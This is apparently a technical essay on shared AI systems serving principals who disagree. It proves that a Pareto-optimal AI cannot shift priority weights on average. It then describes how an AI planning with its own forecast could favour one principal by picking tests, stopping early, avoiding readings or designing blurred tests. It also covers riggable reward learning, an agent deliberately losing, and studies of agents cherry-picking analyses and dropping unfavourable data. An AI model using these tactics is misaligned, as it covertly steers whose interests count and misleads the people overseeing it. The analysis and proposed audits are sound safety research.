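An AI that maximises the Pareto objective exactly gains nothing by pushing weight toward the principal who is easier to satisfy. It plans with the *mixture forecast*, which is the average of the principals' own probability distributions, weighted by their starting priority weights. Under that forecast, each principal's future weight on average equals their present weight, whatever the AI does. The AI can still gain from observations that settle bets, because they spread the weights out without moving the average.

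### A coin that the AI never sees

The proof makes formal use of the hidden fact that Critch called a fiction. Desai and colleagues give the cleanest version. Suppose that, before the AI starts work, somebody tosses a weighted coin whose result, $B$, is 1 with probability $w^1$ and 2 with probability $w^2$. The world then works as principal $B$ believes, and only principal $B$'s utility counts. Nothing changes $B$ afterwards. The AI never sees $B$ directly, but its observations are evidence about it wherever the two principals expect different things.

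In the cake example, one side of the coin stands for a world in which the cake is 90% likely to be red and only Alice's share matters. The other side stands for a world in which it is 90% likely to be green and only Bob's share matters.

The coin turns a problem with two principals into an ordinary planning problem with one forecast and one utility function. A policy's expected utility in the coin problem is $w^1$ times the utility principal 1 expects from it plus $w^2$ times the utility principal 2 expects, which is the Pareto objective. The same policies are therefore best for both, and anything true of a single planner that has to work out a hidden fact is also true of the shared AI.

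Write $P^j(h\mid\pi)$ for the probability that principal $j$ gives to a complete history $h$ if the AI follows policy $\pi$. The mixture forecast is

$$M(h\mid\pi)=w^1P^1(h\mid\pi)+w^2P^2(h\mid\pi).$$

By Bayes' rule, the planner's belief that $B=j$ after history $h$ is $w^jP^j(h\mid\pi)/M(h\mid\pi)$. Each $P^j(h\mid\pi)$ is the probability of the observations given the AI's actions, multiplied by the chance that the policy picks those actions. Both principals know the policy, so the second factor is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the updated weight $\hat w^j(h)$ from the own-forecast objective. The Pareto objective is therefore

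$$\sum_h M(h\mid\pi)\,\bigl[\hat w^1(h)\,U^1(h)+\hat w^2(h)\,U^2(h)\bigr],$$

where $U^j(h)$ means the utility principal $j$ would expect given $h$, if some of what they care about is out of the AI's sight.

This is the own-forecast objective with $M$ in place of the AI's own forecast $Q$. Both versions use the same utilities and the same rule for updating the weights, so the incentive to push the average comes entirely from replacing $Q$ with $M$.

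### Why the average weight stays where it is

Multiply a principal's updated weight by the mixture forecast's probability for the history, and $M$ cancels. Then add up over all histories:

$$M(h\mid\pi)\,\hat w^j(h)=w^j\,P^j(h\mid\pi)$$

$$\sum_h M(h\mid\pi)\,\hat w^j(h)=w^j\sum_h P^j(h\mid\pi)=w^j.$$

The last step holds because principal $j$'s probabilities for all possible histories add up to 1 under any policy. Therefore, no policy can raise or lower the average. The same calculation works from any later point, using the weights at that point.

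Alice expects instrument X to show red with 90% probability, while Bob gives red 10%. If they start with equal weights, the mixture forecast gives red 50%. Seeing red raises Alice's weight to 0.9 and seeing green lowers it to 0.1, so her expected weight is still 0.5.

The AI can't raise Alice's expected weight by choosing when to stop looking, either. Suppose it watches the buses, which Alice thinks are late on 60% of days and Bob on 40%, and each of them starts with a weight of 0.5. The AI plans to stop after one day if the bus is late, because Alice is then ahead, and otherwise to watch for a second day. The first bus is late with 50% probability, which leaves Alice with a weight of 0.6. If the first bus is on time, a late second bus returns her weight to 0.5, and a second on-time bus lowers it to 0.31. The mixture forecast gives those two cases probabilities of 24% and 26%. Her average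 weight is therefore 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08, which is still 0.5. The plan gives her a gain of 0.1 half the time, but a loss of 0.19 about a quarter of the time offsets it.

The same rule applies beyond principals and AI. If one result would raise your confidence, its absence has to lower it, and no plan for gathering evidence can make you expect to end up more confident in a fixed proposition. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates this with a seventeenth-century priest's account of witch trials, in which a good life and a bad life both counted as proof of guilt. The proposition has to be fixed because the proof needs a $B$ that the AI's actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues derive the same equality for an agent learning a reward function that depends only on fixed facts about its environment, and note that the expected reward function is then a *martingale*,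 a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value.

Alice and Bob themselves expect the weights to change. By Alice's beliefs, her weight after a reading of X will average 0.82 (90% of 0.9 plus 10% of 0.1). By Bob's beliefs, Alice's weight will average 0.18. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* describes a similar case in which two rival statistical models start out equally probable. The expected probability of one model rises to 0.60 if it is true and falls to 0.40 if the other is. Each principal can sign the agreement expecting to gain weight, while the AI, which averages their forecasts, expects neither to gain.

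### The instruments again

In the earlier example, the AI knew that X would show red and Y green, and it could then do a job worth 10 to Alice or one worth 1 to Bob. Under the Pareto objective, it plans as though each instrument were equally likely to show either colour. If X shows red, serving Alice scores 9. If X shows green, serving her scores 1, slightly more than the 0.9 for serving Bob. The average is 5, and Y gives the same average.

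| The AI's choice | Own-forecast objective | Pareto objective |
|---|---|---|
| Read X for free | 9 | 5 |
| Read Y for free | 1 | 5 |
| Read neither | 5 | 5 |
| Read X at a cost of 1 to each principal | 8 | 4 |

The AI now refuses the costly reading, and it must, because the Pareto objective is a weighted sum of the payoffs Alice and Bob each expect. If both expect a policy to leave them worse off by 1, its score is lower by 1. An exact maximiser therefore can't choose a policy when another available one looks better to both principals, each judging by their own beliefs.

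The choice of zero on the utility scale also stops mattering. Adding 100 to all of Alice's utilities raises every policy's score by 50, because her average final weight is one half under every policy, so the AI's choice stays the same. For the same reason, Bob can't attract the AI's help by adding 100 to his utilities. Changing the units of his utility has no effect either, as long as the designer adjusts his starting weight to match. He could still attract the AI's help by exaggerating the difference between his best and worst outcomes, as he could with fixed weights.

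### Why the AI's own actions must not count as evidence

The proof uses each principal's probabilities for what the AI observes *given the actions it takes*, as the "do" in Critch's formula indicates.

When both principals agree that an act will bring about an event, causing the event vindicates neither of them. This is why changing the firm's paper supplier scored only 5 on this basis, and why blocking the change also scores 5.

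Leaving the decision to the colleague still scores 5.6 if Alice's 80% and Bob's 20% are forecasts of what the colleague will do. Alice's weight would end at 0.8 or 0.2, and the mixture forecast gives each outcome a 50% chance, so her average weight is still one half. The extra 0.6 comes from letting the bet be settled, and the AI doesn't influence who wins it.

Now suppose the designers score the raw forecasts. Alice's probabilities add up to 1 only across all outcomes under both of the AI's possible actions. Once the AI decides to change the supplier, only the part of her forecast that includes a change still counts. That part totals 0.8, compared with 0.2 for Bob. Her weight goes to 0.8 for certain, and it would go to 0.2 for certain if the AI blocked the change. Her average weight over the two actions is still one half, but the AI chooses its action instead of drawing it at random from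 the principals' forecasts.

A system trained on records of other people's behaviour can make a related mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows which box holds the prize, so in the training data the chosen box is always the one with the prize. The model then has to choose without the expert's knowledge. It picks a box at random, treats the pick as if the expert had made it, and assigns a probability of 100% to the prize being there. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the probability correctly stays at 50%.

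Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. They ran two versions of the model three times each, for twenty rounds per run. The version that took its own past choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two runs, while the version that treated them as interventions found the best machine every time. Six runs are only an illustration, but the mechanism would carry over to a shared AI. If Alice and Bob's firm used to change suppliers mainly when Alice's view of the market was right, an AI trained on the firm's records could place an order and then take its own order as evidence for Alice's view.

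### When the AI forecasts for itself

The cancellation in the proof works only if the AI plans with the same mixture forecast that the weights imply. An AI that plans with a different forecast will generally expect the weights to move.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider two people who start with different beliefs about a yes-or-no question but agree about how reliable a test is. They show that each person expects the test to bring the other's belief closer to their own, and expects a more informative test to bring it closer still. Here the question is whose view of the instruments is right, and the two sets of beliefs are the AI's own and the priority weights.

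Suppose the AI is 95% confident in Alice's view while the weights are equal. It gives red on X a probability of 86% and expects a reading to raise Alice's weight to 0.79 on average. Reading X and serving Alice scores 7.9, compared with 5 for not reading. If the AI is instead 95% confident in Bob's view, it expects a reading to lower Alice's weight to 0.21. Reading would score 2.1, so the AI reads neither instrument and keeps serving Alice at a weight it expects the evidence would lower.

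An AI like this can let the weights drift toward the principal it already believes, or keep them unchanged by making no observations. The AI in the original example could push the weights toward either principal, because its forecast matched neither's and it knew of one instrument that would favour Alice and another that would favour Bob.

Economists have found that differences in belief often create such openings. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study a sender who chooses what public experiment to run to influence a receiver's decision. They give conditions under which the sender gains for almost every pair of starting beliefs, even where the sender would gain nothing if the two shared the same beliefs. Their receiver is a person, not a weighting rule, but the result suggests that an own-forecast AI wouldn't need unusual circumstances to find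 something worth steering.

### When the planning or the weights are approximate

No AI could check every policy against every history in a realistic task. Even for a small grid world, Desai and colleagues used an approximate planner, which worked from a sample of 331 possible beliefs. Suppose a planner like this values the position with equal weights at 4.6 instead of 5, but correctly values the positions after a red and a green reading at 9 and 1. Reading X then looks like an improvement of 0.4, and the AI would accept a loss of nearly that much to each principal. Errors can go in either direction, but a planner that picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick options it has overrated.

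A small mistake in the weights can do the same. The formal definition of the coin problem in Critch's paper, which Critch and Russell repeat, mistakenly multiplies in the starting weight again at every observation. Their proofs don't depend on this error, and Desai and colleagues leave it out. But if an engineer copied the definition literally and Alice started with a weight of 0.6, her weight would rise to 0.92 after five observations that she and Bob had predicted equally well. The AI could favour whoever started with more weight just by making more observations.

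A designer might also have a neural network estimate the weights, but then the arithmetic no longer guarantees a constant average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) points out that transformers, the standard design for language models, don't have the martingale property built in and can satisfy it only approximately.

Measurements on language models support this. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate how strongly six language models believed a claim as they reasoned about it. It then tested whether the starting belief predicted the direction of change, which it shouldn't if beliefs stay constant on average. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, a model that started more confident in the claim tended to raise its confidence more. The effect per step was small for forecasting questions and nearly three times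 as large for questions of value. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, no effect differed significantly from zero.

These were beliefs about events and opinions in models from 2024 and 2025, so the evidence on priority weights is indirect. But if a shared AI's priority weights behaved this way, the AI could increase the leading principal's weight by reasoning for longer, without observing anything new.

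Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *From Drift to Coherence* that the drift can shrink. They asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting it off with five independently drawn answers removed most of the early shift, and fine-tuning against the drift also reduced it substantially without making the answers less accurate. They caution that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

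### When the principals change their minds or step in

The formula scores the beliefs that the principals held at the start, updated on everything the AI has observed. Scoring whatever Alice and Bob currently say would let the AI choose who is well informed, though a designer might prefer it because it sounds more respectful of them.

Suppose Alice and Bob both think a third instrument is equally likely to show red or green. The AI looks at it privately, tells only Alice what it shows, and then takes an official reading. Alice has given the result a probability of 100% and Bob has given it 50%, so her weight rises from one half to two thirds. This raises the score for serving her from 5 to 6.7, whichever colour the instrument shows. Under the exact formula, the official reading doesn't change the weights, because after the private look both principals' original beliefs imply the same result.

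The proof also assumes that the principals leave the AI alone once they have chosen its policy. Critch and Russell leave the case of principals who keep some control to future work, and Desai and colleagues note that a principal who is losing may be tempted to end the cooperation. Suppose Bob will leave the AI to Alice if his weight falls to 0.1, while Alice would stay if hers fell that low. Red on X then makes Bob leave, which takes Alice's weight to 1, and green takes her weight to 0.1. Her average weight is 0.55, and reading X scores 5.5. The AI would now accept a loss of up to 0.5 to each of them for a reading that might make Bob leave.

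Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can shift, on average, which objective it learns. They conclude that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The guarantee for the Pareto objective therefore depends on the principals settling their beliefs, their weights and the updating rule in advance, and not modifying them afterward.

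## Which observations would the AI choose to make?

An AI that maximises the Pareto objective exactly can't gain by pushing the average weight toward Alice or Bob. It may still give up some of what they value to learn something neither of them cares about, because the answer would settle a bet between them.

### What a look at the cake is worth

In the cake example, a robot that has to divide the cake without looking at it does best to share it between Alice and Bob, which gives a Pareto objective of 20. If the robot looks first, it can settle their bet on the colour, from which each of them expects 27. Looking therefore raises the objective from 20 to 27, although the colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys the cake.

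The robot would therefore accept a loss of up to 7 for each principal to see the colour. If each loses 5, perhaps because the cake goes stale while the robot looks for a lamp, Alice and Bob each expect 22 and still prefer this to sharing. Both would vote for looking, although they would have voted against reading instrument X at a loss. This does not establish whether such a bet benefits them.

They agree only if the loss from looking is split fairly evenly between them. Suppose looking takes 12 from Alice and nothing from Bob. Alice now expects 15, less than she would get from sharing, while Bob still expects 27. The average is 21, so the robot looks anyway.

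Economists have long known that people with opposed beliefs will overpay for information. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to stage, where knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is convinced that his horse is the fastest expects to win $90, which is not enough to pay for the race by himself. Several such owners can split the cost, each expecting to profit at the others' expense. A shared AI with the Pareto objective can stage the race itself and charge the owners.

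If Alice and Bob were both 90% sure that the cake was red, looking would be worth nothing, because seeing the colour could not change their weights and the robot would share the cake either way. Hirshleifer reaches the same result for a community of identical people who trade but produce nothing. They should pay nothing to learn the future together, since knowing it would not change what any of them ends up with.

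### How much disagreement it takes

Let each principal give probability $p$ to their own colour. Each then expects $30p$ from the bet and 20 from sharing, so the bet is better when

$$30p>20,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

When each principal's confidence $p$ is above two thirds, the observation is worth $30p-20$, which is 1 at 70% confidence, 7 at 90% and 10 at certainty. Below two thirds, it is worth nothing.

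The threshold is the value of half a cake divided by the value of a whole one. If a whole cake were worth 30 and half were worth 15, any disagreement would make the bet attractive. If half were worth 25, each principal would have to be more than 83% sure of being right. The less people gain from having a whole cake instead of half, the more strongly they have to disagree before the AI chooses to find out who is right.

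Small disagreements can add up, though. Suppose the robot can't see the cake's colour but can read an unrelated gauge. Alice thinks each reading has a 60% chance of being high, and Bob thinks 40%. A single reading raises the leader's weight only to 0.6, so the robot still shares the cake and the reading is worth nothing. After two high readings, however, Alice's weight is 0.69 and she gets the whole cake. After two low readings, Bob gets it all. Two readings together are therefore worth 0.4.

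With enough free readings, the score approaches 30, because Alice and Bob are each sure that a long record will prove them right. A robot with enough time to take those readings could therefore turn a mild disagreement about a gauge into a bet for the whole cake.

The value of another reading depends on how far ahead one principal already is. If Alice and Bob disagreed about the gauge as sharply as they do about the cake, 90% to 10%, the first reading would be worth 7. The leader would then have 0.9 of the weight, and a second reading would be worth only 0.9. The second reading could bring the principals level again, in which case the robot would share, but it couldn't put the trailing principal ahead.

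### Choosing a test for its result

An AI with the own-forecast objective has a further reason to look, because it may know how a test will turn out. With the two instruments, it reads X because it expects red. If no available test is likely to give the result it wants, it may find another that is less informative but more useful to it.

Alonso and Câmara give an example of this. A politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat gives these values probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, so he expects 1.7. The politician expects less from her own project. Her probabilities are 85%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 1.1. Each knows the other's view.

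The politician expects that a pilot scheme revealing the exact benefit would reduce the bureaucrat's effort to 1.1 on average. But she can design one that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, his estimate of the benefit rises to 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, while he puts the chance at only 60%, so she expects this scheme to raise his effort to 1.8 on average.

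Alonso and Câmara find that, in cases like this, the person choosing the test does best with one whose favourable results they consider more likely than the other person does. An own-forecast AI is in the politician's position, and the weighting rule takes the bureaucrat's place. The AI may gain from a test that doesn't distinguish between some of the possibilities, even if it expects a thorough test to hurt the principal it favours.

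### Stopping while ahead

The AI doesn't need to foresee any result if it can decide when to stop. Suppose Alice thinks a gauge shows red 75% of the time and Bob thinks it shows red 25% of the time. The AI knows that the true figure is 50%, so both are equally wrong. It can take up to six free readings, after which it can do a job worth 10 to Alice or a job worth 1 to Bob. Each red reading triples the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, and each green one divides it by three. One possible run goes like this:

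| Reading | Colour | Alice's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.50 |
| 1 | Green | 0.25 |
| 2 | Red | 0.50 |
| 3 | Red | 0.75 |
| 4 | Green | 0.50 |
| 5 | Green | 0.25 |
| 6 | Red | 0.50 |

The own-forecast AI continues after the first two readings and stops after the third, when serving Alice scores 7.5. If it had taken all six readings, the weights would have ended where they started, and the score would have been 5. The AI's record shows two reds out of three, and all three readings are genuine.

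Red is ahead at some point in 69% of runs of six readings. If the AI stops as soon as red is ahead, it scores about 5.8 on average. With no limit on the number of readings, it can be certain of putting Alice ahead, because red eventually leads by one in a long enough run of 50–50 readings.

The mixture forecast instead puts the chance of Alice ever taking the lead at two thirds. In the other third of cases her weight sinks toward zero, so her average weight is still 0.5. An AI that plans with this forecast takes those losing runs into account, while one that knows the readings are 50–50 expects to recover from any bad start.

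### Refusing a free reading

A single planner with fixed goals never loses by receiving free information, because it can ignore what it learns. The same holds for the Pareto objective. The weights change after an observation, but the changes cancel out on average if the AI sticks to its earlier plan.

They do not always cancel for an own-forecast AI. Reading instrument Y lowers the AI's score from 5 to 1, even when taking the reading carries no penalty, because the AI already knows that green will move the weight to Bob. It would let each principal lose nearly 4 to avoid taking the reading.

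*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, describes a similar case with a single objective. An AI has to find out whether people want cake or death by asking one of two guards, one of whom always lies. It must work out which guard is truthful and then take that guard's answer as final. Suppose it has almost identified the truthful guard, expects that guard to answer "cake", and finds death much easier to provide. It then does best to stop investigating just before it is certain, so that it never has to accept the answer.

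### Rules with a threshold

The proof that expected weights stay constant doesn't determine how often Alice's weight will pass a particular mark. That matters if a designer replaces gradual priorities with a rule about who is in charge. Suppose Alice has a weight of 0.3, Bob has 0.7, and Alice takes control of the AI if her weight reaches 0.5. The AI scores 10 when it works for Alice and 1 when it works for Bob. It forecasts with the mixture, so it can't expect to raise her weight on average.

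The same numbers appear in a well-known economics example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the whole result. With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that settles the question leads to a conviction 30% of the time, and the best investigation for the prosecutor leads to one 60% of the time.

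It works by being deliberately imprecise. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also does so in three sevenths of the cases where the defendant is innocent. For the shared AI, the equivalent is a test that Alice thinks is certain to show red and that Bob thinks has a 3/7 chance of doing so. The sums are:

$$\text{chance of red}=0.3\times 1+0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7}=0.6$$

$$\text{Alice's weight after red}=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.6}=0.5$$

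Green would rule out Alice's view, so her weight after green is 0. Her average weight is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But she takes control 60% of the time, and the AI's expected score is 6.4. It would be 3.7 with a test that settled who was right, and 1 with no test.

The AI gets this result by choosing a test that leaves Alice with exactly the 0.5 she needs when she wins and nothing when she loses. No honest test can do better, because if she had more than a 60% chance of ending with at least 0.5, her average final weight would be above her starting weight of 0.3. In general, her best chance is her starting weight divided by the threshold, so raising the threshold to two thirds would reduce it to 45%.

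Bob might accept this arithmetic and still object that, by his own beliefs, Alice has a 43% chance of taking control, whereas a conclusive test would have given her none. The AI has not lied to him or hidden a reading. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge knows why the prosecutor chose the investigation and still convicts, because 50% is the right estimate of the probability of guilt after such a result.

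An AI that can't design its own tests can get the same 60% by choosing when to stop. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, study a leader who has no private information and controls only how long public evidence keeps arriving, like a committee chair who decides when to call the vote. If belief starts at $p$ and the leader stops at either a lower limit $p_L$ or an upper limit $p_H$, the chance of reaching the upper one first is

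$$\frac{p-p_L}{p_H-p_L}.$$

If the leader stops when belief reaches 0.5 and otherwise continues until it is almost zero, this gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The formula assumes evidence arrives in very small steps. With the 75–25 gauge, a single red reading would take Alice from 0.3 to 0.56, past 0.5, and her chance of ever taking control would be 53%. The leader also loses influence if the decision-maker can easily gather evidence herself, because he must then supply enough to stop her from looking further.

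These gains disappear if the AI divides its time in proportion to the weights. Alice's share would then equal her weight, and every test would leave her expected share at 0.3.

The cake robot's response is not proportional either. It changes its behaviour when Alice's weight passes one third or two thirds. But at those points the options on either side score the same, so the robot gains nothing by nudging her weight just past either point. Under the rule about control, by contrast, the score jumps from 1 to 10.

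As Alice's weight increases, the cake robot's best score falls from 30 to 20, stays flat, then rises back to 30. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that anyone whose payoff curve bends upward like this does best by revealing everything. So if one free test is a blurred version of another, an AI with the Pareto objective never does better with the blurred one, though an AI under a threshold rule may well prefer the blurred one.

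### Telling the motives apart

An AI may make an observation to improve a decision, settle a bet or favour one principal. Buying a reliable weather forecast before doing the laundry improves a decision. If Alice and Bob both thought a dry afternoon was 50% likely, the forecast would raise the expected value for each of them from 6 to 8, because the robot would use the garden only when it was going to stay dry. Looking at the cake settles a bet, and reading instrument X favours Alice. All three look the same from the outside, but how the AI would behave if circumstances changed depends on its reason for looking.

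| Motive for looking | Would it pay if the principals made the same forecasts? | Would it pay if it will act the same way whatever it sees? | Would it pay to avoid looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Settling bets | No | No | No |
| Favouring a principal | No | Yes | Yes, if the result would hurt the favourite |

The middle column gives the clearest test. Under the Pareto objective, a reading has no value if it can't change anything the AI does later. If an AI gives something up for such a reading, neither better decisions nor bets can explain the choice. The own-forecast AI does this when it gives something up to read X even though it would have served Alice anyway.

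Stopping early is weaker evidence that the AI wants to favour someone. If each of the six readings in the earlier example slightly reduced the payoff, an AI with the Pareto objective would stop after two reds, because nothing in the remaining four could make it switch to Bob's job. After two greens it would continue, because more greens might make it switch. It would therefore stop when Alice is ahead and continue when she is behind, without any wish to favour her.

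*Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2020), an experiment on people, suggests how to deal with this. Participants chose between two options, one of which would reduce another person's pay. They did not know which option was harmful, but they could receive free evidence for as long as they liked, and they saw the updated probability after each piece. In one randomly assigned group, one of the options also earned the participant extra money. This group was more likely to stop after evidence that the profitable option was harmless and to continue after evidence that it was harmful. The comparison group, which had no money at stake, showed how people would search without the selfish motive.

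For a shared AI with explicit utilities, the equivalent is to add 100 to all of one principal's utilities and change nothing else. This doesn't affect which readings are best under the Pareto objective, but it may change which reading an own-forecast AI chooses. In the earlier example, adding 100 to Bob's utilities made the own-forecast AI read Y instead of X.

Language models don't come with utilities that testers can adjust, so testers have to rely on patterns in the models' choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), on AI agents that analyse data, points out that reviewing one finished analysis often can't show whether the agent picked it from many because it supported a preferred conclusion. Repeated runs can show more. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents replayed an analysis of employment data. They chose options, such as a particular measure of employment,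 between 2 and 12.6 times as often when those options gave the most statistically significant result. Two AI reviewers still judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound.

The timing of a choice also matters. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent helping with product experiments sometimes suggested dropping readings from unfavourable days to please users who wanted a positive result. The team now audits completed sessions for exclusions added afterwards and for experiments extended after someone had seen the results. Neither study involved principals with competing forecasts, but the same kind of audit could check each decision to stop or continue against the priority weights at that moment.

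## Is this the same as an AI manipulating its own objective?

The two are nearly the same mathematically. An AI that is still learning its objective may be able to choose what it learns, and an own-forecast AI does much the same when it reads instrument X to raise Alice's weight. Armstrong and colleagues' theory of a single learner applies to principals with few changes. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a learner is trying to find something out, but there is no fact about whether Alice's or Bob's wishes are the right ones.

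### The child's three sets of expectations

In the theory, a *learning process* is any rule that takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function. For the child choosing a career, the history is which parent the child asked and what that parent answered. The rule gives probability 1 to whichever career the parent named.

The definition is deliberately loose because some rules look like learning but aren't. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin lying on a rock. An AI will adopt one objective if it finds the coin showing heads and another if it finds tails. It starts at 50–50 between the two and updates on what it sees, but it can also turn the coin over before looking, which changes the objective it adopts.

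The child's rule stays the same throughout what follows. Only its expectations about the parents change.

Suppose first that the child is sure its parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. Asking either of them reveals something that was already true. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, which means that the objective depends only on facts the agent cannot change. Write $\mu$ for an environment, a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. A process is uninfluenceable if we can give each environment its own fixed probabilities for the reward functions, $P(R\mid\mu)$, such that after any history $h$

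$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent may be unsure which environment it is in, but its actions only help it to find out.

If the child instead knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the average reward function it learns depends on its policy. (An average of reward functions is another reward function. Half banker and half doctor pays half of each reward.)

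In a stranger case between these, the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so it expects "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks. The process is *unriggable*, meaning that at every stage the average objective is the same whatever the agent goes on to do. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because that would require each possible world to have one right objective regardless of which parent the child asks. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the child certain that banking is the right objective, while asking the father would make it certain of medicine, so no fixed objective for that world is consistent with both outcomes.

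| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| They disagree in a known way | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, for the same reason that the average weight stays constant under the Pareto objective.

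In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a parallel with treatment effects. An uninfluenceable learning process resembles a treatment that has no effect on any individual, while an unriggable one resembles a treatment that has no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, but a doctor who knew which patients it helped could give it only to them.

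Such a balanced average is also fragile. Suppose the child whose parents answer independently overhears its mother praising a bank and now thinks there is an 80% chance she will say "banker". The chance that the father will say it is still 50%, so the process has become riggable.

### Cake or death

Armstrong had worked on the problem for some years before this theory. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent considers it equally likely that it should value cake or death, and it can ask someone whose answer will settle the question.

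An agent can go wrong by judging future actions by its present values. If it asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one, which is worth 0.5 by its present half-and-half values. The other half of the time it will hear "death" and cause three, which is worth 1.5 by those values, so the average is 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

The robot that divides Alice and Bob's cake could make this mistake too. With its current equal weights, giving Alice a whole red cake scores 15 and sharing it scores 20. A robot that judged its later choices by those weights would therefore refuse to look at the cake, and Alice and Bob would miss out on a bet they both wanted.

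A better-designed agent judges each future action by the values it will hold at that time, but it may still avoid an answer it can foresee, like the AI that questioned the two guards. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it scores 1 by asking and still scores 1.5 by not asking. If cakes had been easier to make, it would have made an effort to get the same answer. Armstrong calls this behaviour motivated value selection. The own-forecast AI is in the same position with its instruments.

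Armstrong's first remedy was a rule called "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. This is the constant average again, and Armstrong found a case where an agent can follow the rule and still avoid information. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right value. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easy one, for an expected score of 1.5. A reliable source is about to reveal that the right value is the *hard* one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the right thing and score 1, so it avoids the source. This doesn't break the rule, because cake and death are each still 50% likely to be right whether it listens or not.

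The average hides a change that depends on a further fact. If cake is the easy one, listening moves the probability of cake to 0, and if cake is the hard one, listening moves it to 1. So Armstrong strengthened the rule. For every fact $f$ and every action $a$, the expected later probability that a utility function $u$ is correct, given $f$, must equal its present probability given $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(u\text{ is correct}\mid f,a)\bigr]=P(u\text{ is correct}\mid f).$$

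Armstrong admitted that it wasn't clear how to build an agent that meets this condition, and turned to a different design that compensates the agent for changes in its values.

In the 2020 paper's chess example, an agent exploits the same gap. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play. If it plays white, its objective is for white to win, and if it plays black, its objective is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the objectives without swapping the sides. Each objective is 50% likely either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them and then loses on purpose, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

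### What a riggable process can lead to

Armstrong and colleagues define "sacrificing reward with certainty" strictly. The best result the agent could get from its chosen policy must be worse than the worst result it could get from some other policy, for every reward function it might learn.

With an unriggable process, the highest-scoring policy never does this. Suppose we choose a threshold for each reward function that is below all of the alternative policy's results and above all of the chosen policy's. If both policies lead to the same average objective, they face the same average threshold. The alternative must then have the higher score, so the agent would have picked it.

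With a riggable process there is no such protection, although the agent may happen to behave well with the rewards it has. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rule for choosing among them alone. (It also has to send averages to averages.) Their proof relies on rewards like these, shown here for the child who knows what each parent will say:

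| | If the child asks its mother | If the child asks its father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker's reward | 1 | 2 |
| Doctor's reward | −1 | 0 |

Asking the mother makes the child a banker, for a reward of 1, while asking the father makes it a doctor, for a reward of 0. So it asks the mother, even though asking the father would have been worth one point more to either a banker or a doctor.

For a shared AI, relabelling means replacing Alice and Bob with two people who have different utility functions. If the weighting is riggable, then for some pair of utility functions the AI will certainly harm both principals. Testing the AI on a few pairs where it does no harm won't rule this out.

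The remaining theorem looks reassuring at first. Any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour, as long as we allow enough possible environments. The catch is in how the counterpart works. Consider again the child whose parents answer independently. We need one fixed objective for each of the four worlds:

- where the parents disagree, half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's;
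- where both say "banker", one and a half times the banker's reward *minus* half the doctor's;
- where both say "doctor", the same with the careers exchanged.

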